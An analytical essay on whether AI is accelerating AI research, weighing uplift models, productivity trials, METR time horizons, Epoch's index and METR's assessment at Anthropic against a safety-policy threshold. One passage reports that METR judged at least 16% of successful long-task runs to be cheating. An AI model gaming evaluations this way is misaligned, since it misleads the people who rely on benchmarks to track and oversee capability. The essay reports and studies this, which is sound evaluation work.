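The coding speed-up alone is therefore a poor guide to the uplift. Kwa starts from the amount of code produced, using Anthropic's report that its contributors merge eight times as much per day as before. With β at 0.5, an eightfold increase implies that coding is 23 times as fast if σ is 0.5, but only 4.8 times as fast if σ is 2. The uplift is almost the same in both cases, 2.75x and 2.91x. METR's *Uplift is insensitive to σ, assuming ~8× code output* explains that two effects nearly cancel. When code is a poor substitute for other work, coding must have sped up much more for output to rise eightfold,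 but the additional code is worth less. The cancellation is partly luck, since it is closest when code output rises about 7.4x.

If AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, Kwa's range falls to between 2.33x and 2.66x. His central estimate is about 2.5x.

This is much higher than the 1.26x calculated earlier for the same eightfold increase with the GitHub elasticity of 0.25. That calculation held the amount of other work fixed, whereas in Kwa's model researchers use the time they save to do more of it. His formula gives about 2.5x at an elasticity of 0.25 only if coding has become about 270 times as fast and takes up 1.5% of researchers' time. Kwa finds these values implausible and rules out elasticities below 0.5.

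Anthropic said in April 2026 that AI had sped up its overall progress by well under 2x. This is compatible with a larger uplift for its researchers, because progress also depends on computing power. Under one proposed formula that Kwa cites, a researcher uplift of 2.83x speeds up research and development by 1.77x.

### The inputs nobody has measured well

Kwa's result depends heavily on β, the share of their time researchers used to spend coding, and hardly at all on σ. He set β to 0.5 because that was roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable. With σ at 1, the uplift is 8^β, which is 1.9x if β is 0.3 and 4.3x if it is 0.7. If β is below a third, the uplift is less than 2x even if every new line of code is as good as the old ones.

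The new lines may well be worth less. In METR's first trial, the ten programmers with usable data wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines per task when AI was allowed. If Anthropic's code is 1.83 times as long for the same functions, the real increase is 4.4x, and Kwa's range falls to 1.84x to 2.08x. METR's Nate Rush thinks longer code and low-value code together could reduce the real increase to about 2.5x. With β at 0.5 and σ at 1, that gives an uplift of about 1.6x.

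Kwa also assumes that researchers divide their time to produce the most value, although they may write extra code because it is fun or because they overestimate how much AI helps. On the other hand, AI probably speeds up some of the other work. If it made that work 1.3 times as fast, the estimate of 2.83x would rise to 3.2x.

Anthropic could narrow the range by recording how its researchers spend their time. The increase in code equals the coding speed-up multiplied by the change in time spent coding. If researchers still code for as much of the day as before, an eightfold increase means they code eight times as fast, and σ is close to 1. Someone would have to read a sample of the new code to find out how much of it is useful.

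## Telling a step change from a steady or faster trend

Steady improvement in AI can feel like a leap to a user, for example when an agent has just become good enough that delegating to it saves time. To find out whether the AI itself improved suddenly, researchers can keep the work the same and change only the model, repeat an old trial, calculate how far ahead of the trend a single result came, or look for a date when the trend's slope changed.

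### Changing only the model

Two randomized trials by the economist Ali Merali gave workers models of different sizes and ages. In one, reported in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2024), 300 professional translators translated short English texts into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic. Each did one task without AI, then five more with either one of 13 language models or no AI. Those with AI took 31% less time. Among the models, each tenfold increase in the computing power used for training cut the time by 12.3% and raised grades by 0.18 standard deviations. The time saved per tenfold increase was 21% for slower translators and 5% for faster ones.

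A second paper with the same main title, Merali's *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025), tested more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers on tasks such as revising a financial report or evaluating contracts. It also used 13 models and a group without AI. Each year of model progress cut task time by about 8%, a speed-up of 1.09x. The p-value of 0.04 implies a confidence interval from almost nothing to about 15%. The reduction was 10.7% a year on analysis and writing, and 4.8% on tasks with several steps in other software, though the 4.8% could be due to chance.

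If the time needed for a task fell by 8% a year, it would take more than eight years to halve. METR's time horizons doubled every few months over much of the same period, so time horizons can grow quickly while task times fall slowly.

Neither trial identifies a generation of models that stands out. Merali's main results come from straight lines fitted through all the models, which assumes steady progress rather than testing for it. The second trial is also too small to compare individual models. If its participants were split equally into 14 groups, each group had about 36 people. Assuming times varied as much as in the Google trial, a comparison of two models would reliably detect only speed-ups of about 1.6x or larger, and a 1.6x speed-up is more than five years of progress at the measured rate.

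Pooling all the older models and all the newer ones would help, but the analysis would then have to separate a step from the trend, which roughly doubles the error. The smallest step it could reliably detect would still be about 1.4x, equivalent to four years of progress.

The 8% may also overstate progress between models. Merali measures each model's release date in months since November 2022 and gives the group without AI a value of zero. Unless the regression has a separate term for having any AI, some of the benefit of having AI will look like progress between models. Suppose 13 models came out evenly over 30 months and each cut task time by 30%. A line fitted through them and an equally large group without AI would show time falling by about 5% a year, even though no model was better than another.

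The design could also miss a real step change. Participants had only a text chat window, so the study would not have detected a large improvement in newer models' ability to use tools. Participants also lowered the quality of the best models' work. On the analysis and writing tasks, the strongest models working alone earned grades between 5 and 6 out of 7, while people using them got about 4.3, the same as people using much weaker models. A step change in the models' own work would therefore have disappeared once a person edited it.

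### Repeating a trial after the tools change

METR's two trials with open-source programmers are the closest thing to a repeated comparison of work with and without AI. In early 2025, tasks took 1.19 times as long with AI as without it. In the second trial, which began that August, the ratio was 0.82 for programmers who had returned from the first. Dividing the second ratio by the first gives 0.69, so the effect of AI on speed improved by a factor of about 1.45.

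If we treat the trials as independent, the interval around that improvement runs from 1.05x to 2x, which suggests that something changed. But only 10 of the original 16 programmers returned, and the 1.19 is an average for all 16. If AI slowed those 10 less than the others the first time, part of the improvement comes from the change in participants.

The lower pay in the second trial may also have changed who returned and which tasks they submitted. METR calls the new data "only very weak evidence" for the size of any speedup.

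Even if the improvement were measured perfectly, two averages couldn't show when it happened. One average from the first half of 2025 and another from the months after August fit steady progress as well as a jump in July or in November. A researcher could split the second trial by month, but each month would have too few tasks for a precise comparison. If the trial's roughly 800 tasks were spread evenly over six months and varied as much as those in the first trial, comparing two neighboring months would reliably detect only a change of at least about 1.5x.

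A trial can miss a jump entirely if participants withhold the tasks that AI speeds up most. Suppose a programmer submits ten one-hour tasks, each with a time ratio of 0.9. Then a new agent cuts the ratio to 0.2 on three of them, and the programmer stops submitting that kind of task because they no longer want to do it by hand. The measured ratio stays at 0.9, but the true ratio across all ten tasks falls to 0.69, which raises the speed-up from 1.1x to 1.45x within a month.

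### How early did Claude Opus 4.6 come?

A single surprising result is easier to date. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, was 12 hours. According to Lee, that was twice the estimate for the previous leader, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released only two months earlier.

The horizon doubled in the two months between GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. If horizons normally double every four months, Claude Opus 4.6 was about two months ahead of the trend. But METR's interval for its horizon runs from 5 to 66 hours. The table shows how much the estimate varies across that interval, taking GPT-5.2's horizon as exactly six hours.

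| True horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 | Compared with GPT-5.2 | Position against the trend |
|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 0.8x | 3 months behind |
| 8 hours | 1.3x | On trend |
| 12 hours | 2x | 2 months ahead |
| 20 hours | 3.3x | 5 months ahead |
| 66 hours | 11x | 12 months ahead |

The extremes probably exaggerate the uncertainty, because the two models attempted the same tasks and an unusually easy suite would have raised both horizons. The middle rows are more worrying. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing one task could have moved the estimate, then about 14.5 hours, to something like 8 or 20. One task could therefore determine whether a model appears to be on trend or five months ahead.

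Cheating can also raise the top of the curve. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026) reports that METR reviewed tasks longer than eight hours and judged at least 16% of the runs scored as successes to be illegitimate.

METR's estimates at 80% success show a much smaller jump, from 55 minutes for GPT-5.2 to 70 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6. That is a 27% gain, while doubling every four months would give 41% in two months. People also picked out this pair of models because the gap between them was large. When companies release a dozen models a year and every estimate is noisy, the largest gap is usually partly due to luck.

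Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview two months after Opus 4.6. METR could only say that Mythos Preview's time horizon was at least 16 hours, so *Over eight months of progress in two* uses the model's score on a capabilities index to estimate the increase. It estimates about 2.86 doublings, which would take the horizon from 12 hours to 87. If horizons normally double every four months, Mythos Preview would be more than nine months ahead of the trend.

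The conversion assumes that the old relationship between index and horizon still held for a model well beyond the tested range. By September, according to press reports, the best models could complete tasks of about one work week, less than half of 87 hours. METR had changed its tasks by then, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but the gap suggests that 87 hours was too high.

### Finding a bend in April 2024

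With many models instead of two, researchers can fit a break. A simple version is

score = a + b × time + c × time since the break + d × (1 after the break, 0 before)

The slope before the break is b. If c is positive, the trend became steeper, and if d is positive, there was a step. If both are zero, one straight line is enough. The researcher finds the date of the break by trying every month and keeping the one that leaves the smallest errors.

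Epoch AI, in *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, reports a bend of this kind in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). After April 2024, the best available score grew by roughly 15 points a year, about 90% faster than before, which implies an earlier rate of about 8 points a year.

*Reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering, seem to have arrived too late to be the cause, though they are an obvious candidate. OpenAI previewed the first of them, o1, in September 2024, five months after the change in the best available scores.

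But the April date depends on what kind of break we fit. Suppose the index rose by 8 points a year until September 2024, jumped 3 points when reasoning models arrived, and then rose by 15 points a year. If we fit two lines that have to meet, they will meet where the later line, extended backwards, crosses the earlier one. The 3-point gap closes at 7 points a year, so the lines cross about five months earlier, in April. A small jump in September can therefore look like a change of slope in April. With few record-setting models between those dates, the data may not distinguish the two, so the April date is weak evidence against reasoning models as the cause.

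Searching over dates also makes it easier to find a break that isn't there, because one of many candidate months is likely to fit well by chance. Researchers need a stricter threshold for significance than if they had named the month beforehand. They should also compare the broken line with a smooth curve, since two lines will fit a gradually steepening trend better than one.

METR's time horizons give some support for faster progress from 2024. *METR Time Horizons* notes that METR first suggested a faster trend from that year based on only six models, and treats the January 2026 update as confirmation. This slightly overstates the evidence, because METR partly remeasured the same models, but the update also added newer models that continued the steeper trend.

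Epoch's index has shown no bend since 2024 as large as that year's. In September 2026, Epoch put growth since September 2024 at about 14 points a year, close to its earlier figure. So the next two claims of a leap, about coding agents and about Anthropic, concern changes that Epoch's industry-wide trend doesn't clearly show.

### Did coding agents leap in late 2025?

Many people who use coding agents thought the agents improved abruptly around the end of 2025. Participants in METR's second trial also told METR that AI now helped them more. In *wunan's Shortform*, wunan reports that an Anthropic system card, which describes a model's tests, gave a median self-reported uplift of 2x among heavy users and a mean above 3x. wunan doesn't believe the figures and cites METR's first trial as a reason.

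These reports are good evidence that people changed how they worked. By early 2026, Claude Code wrote about 4% of commits on GitHub, according to METR, and programmers were running several agents at once. But the reports don't reliably show that the agents' abilities jumped at a particular date, because a person who tries agents again after a bad experience will notice all the improvement since then at once.

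The ideal test of the claim would be to fit a break to monthly time ratios from a single group of programmers. Nobody has published such a series. The second METR trial covers the right months but has the problems already described. The monthly records that He and colleagues studied can't be used to identify a break in November either, because those records didn't distinguish real model releases from an imaginary one.

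Benchmarks don't show a clear leap either. METR first estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, was 4.5 months ahead of trend, but the model's raw success rates suggested a lead of only a month or two.

Some people look at revenue instead. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, finds that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2x in 2024, 4.7x in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8x in early 2026. This looks like a slope change, but Todd explains that it could happen without any company speeding up. OpenAI had been growing 3-4x a year and Anthropic about 10x, so the total grows faster as Anthropic becomes a larger part of it.

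Suppose OpenAI starts with 90% of revenue and grows 3.5x a year, while Anthropic starts with 10% and grows 10x. Their combined revenue then grows 4.2x in the first year, 5.1x in the second and 6.6x in the third, although neither company's growth rate has changed. Average time savings can accelerate in the same way when the heaviest users make up more of the sample each month.

The evidence for a leap in late 2025 therefore still comes mostly from users' reports. The leap may well have happened. Programmers would have clearly noticed a 1.3x jump in their speed, but it would have been hard to detect in any of the data researchers have collected.

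### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR had much better data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which it published on November 5. Its staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, conducted about 15 interviews and examined internal records on training, staffing, AI use and unreleased models. They wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before and, if so, whether AI was the reason.

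The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. METR estimates that scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable choices of analysis. Overall, METR judges that models are improving at about twice the earlier rate on well-specified tasks, though it wouldn't be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

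METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), but stresses how uncertain that share is. Progress is at 1.9 times the old rate, so if that share is right, it would have been at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's contribution. METR thinks other causes played a larger part in late 2025. It is confident that training compute did not start growing faster.

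Anthropic's employees gave much higher figures in informal Slack polls. Users of the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. That was double the figure staff gave a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people had answered with little effort and one person's speedup is not the same as the company's. METR's own trial had shown that self-reported speedups can be far from measured ones.

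Outsiders can't check most of this reasoning. Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't public, and METR writes that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster. He agreed with many of the conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

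There are still reasons to take METR's judgment seriously. It accepted no payment, and it disclosed that one team member had received a job offer from Anthropic during the project and declined it. Its staff had also expected to find less. But the published case rests mainly on one index, which covers tasks with easily checked results and increasingly saturated benchmarks.

### One jump at Mythos, or a steeper line?

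An index can gain the same amount in a year by rising twice as fast throughout or by jumping once and otherwise rising at its old rate. METR's figures can help show how the two paths would differ during the year. The AECI trend now rises about 29 points a year, according to *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), so the earlier rate must have been about 15. The table divides the year from October 2025 to October 2026 at the announcement of Mythos Preview in April. Its figures are illustrative and assume a total gain of 28.5 points in every row.

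| | Gain before April | Jump in April | Gain after April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steeper line from October 2025 | 14.3 | 0 | 14.3 |
| One jump, same slope | 7.5 | 13.5 | 7.5 |
| Jump, then 1.63 times the slope | 7.5 | 8.8 | 12.2 |

The months after April are the most useful for telling these rows apart, because a single jump predicts about half as much progress in those months as a steeper trend does.

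A single jump is a reasonable reading of the models Anthropic has released. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, was always skeptical of that reading but accepts that the public models could be seen as showing a step at Mythos and the same rate of progress otherwise. He argues that the unreleased models rule out this reading. METR had scores for three recent ones, Models 2, 3 and 4, which finished training between July and October. Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5 had estimated an acceleration of 1.7x, and adding the newer internal models raised the estimate to 1.9x.

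dprkay redrew METR's chart in several ways, with help from Claude, and agrees that a jump alone doesn't fit. But a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one fits quite well. If AI's help takes ten weeks to affect new models, the best slope after the jump becomes 1.69 times the earlier one. These are one person's fits to a published chart, but they show that the step and the slope change aren't really rivals. Part of the 1.9 could be a leap that won't recur, and the rest a faster rate that might continue.

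Some of the internal models may also add little new information. Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 have the same dates as public models and score within 1.6 to 1.7 points of them, a difference of about three weeks of progress at the current rate. dprkay suspects that each is a version of the same underlying model as its public counterpart, which would make them hardly independent measurements.

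The slope also depends on which models are included. The Opus line alone has recently risen by almost 35 points a year, faster than the larger Mythos models. If both trends continued, Opus would overtake Mythos. dprkay's explanation is that Anthropic can now train Opus on Mythos's output, which would make part of the rise a one-time catch-up.

Greater size could explain why Mythos Preview is so much better than Opus 4.7, even though METR found that training compute did not grow faster. This is because, as dprkay suggests, Mythos Preview could have been on the compute trend set by Opus 4.5 and 4.6, while the later Opus 4.7 and 4.8 were well below it. METR saw Anthropic's compute figures but the public did not, so nobody outside can check this.

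### Spending, catching up and OpenAI

A steeper trend line doesn't show what caused the acceleration. According to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it, and they leave open how much came from AI.

Suppose an index rises by 10 points each time a company doubles its research budget. If the budget doubles every year, the index gains 10 points a year. If the company starts quadrupling its budget every year instead, the index gains 20 points a year, even if AI contributed nothing.

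METR's claim about training compute rules out only one form of this explanation. Anthropic could still have spent more on researchers, data or experiments. Of the 11 researchers METR quotes, two mentioned hiring, and one of them called it the biggest factor, according to dprkay. Spending and AI's contribution also overlap, because running agents for every researcher is a large and growing expense. An economist may count that expense as an input, while METR attributes the resulting progress to AI.

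Anthropic may also have been catching up after a slow period. The ratio of 1.9 depends as much on the earlier rate as on the current one. If Anthropic's normal rate before October 2025 was 18 points a year, and the 15 used in the ratio reflects a slow period, the acceleration is 1.6x instead of 1.9x. METR lists an unusually low early growth rate among the reasons its estimate could be too high.

Bot Mutiny reports that METR gets 1.4x when it includes models from all developers, which fits this explanation. METR says the reason may be that Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models, or that Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Only the first would make Anthropic's acceleration look larger than it was.

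OpenAI's figures from later in November more directly challenge the idea that AI assistance alone could double a leading company's pace. On a metric similar to METR's main one, OpenAI found only a small increase in its models' rate of progress, according to Mother Jones, even though many of its researchers use AI worth tens of thousands of dollars a day. If AI assistance had such a large effect, we would expect a bigger increase at OpenAI. Perhaps Anthropic uses AI better, or OpenAI had less room to catch up. Finding out would require the same analysis of both companies' internal data.

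### A threshold at exactly two

Whether the rate of progress has doubled matters in practice because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for it. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes the threshold as a year in which a company makes as much progress as it would have made in two years at the earlier rate, with automation plausibly responsible for a substantial part. Meeting it requires a slope change with a particular cause, and doubling each researcher's productivity would not be enough.

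The available estimates are close to the threshold of 2. In its August risk report, Anthropic put the acceleration below 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the models of July 15 had already crossed the threshold. Zinner adds that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private version of the same report, though most of the researchers involved, at both organizations, leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by then. The later estimate has an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, which is too wide to distinguish 1.9 from 2.

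On November 10, Anthropic said in a filing for its stock-market listing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. Its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, said that model alone did not appear to meet the threshold.

A forecast can warn of a step change in time to act, but a break fitted to past data rarely does. Several models have to appear after a bend in the trend before anyone can distinguish it from noise, and by then the research behind those models is finished. Anthropic's first filing, in October, warned that the company might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred. Zinner reports that a week later the company added that this had already happened.
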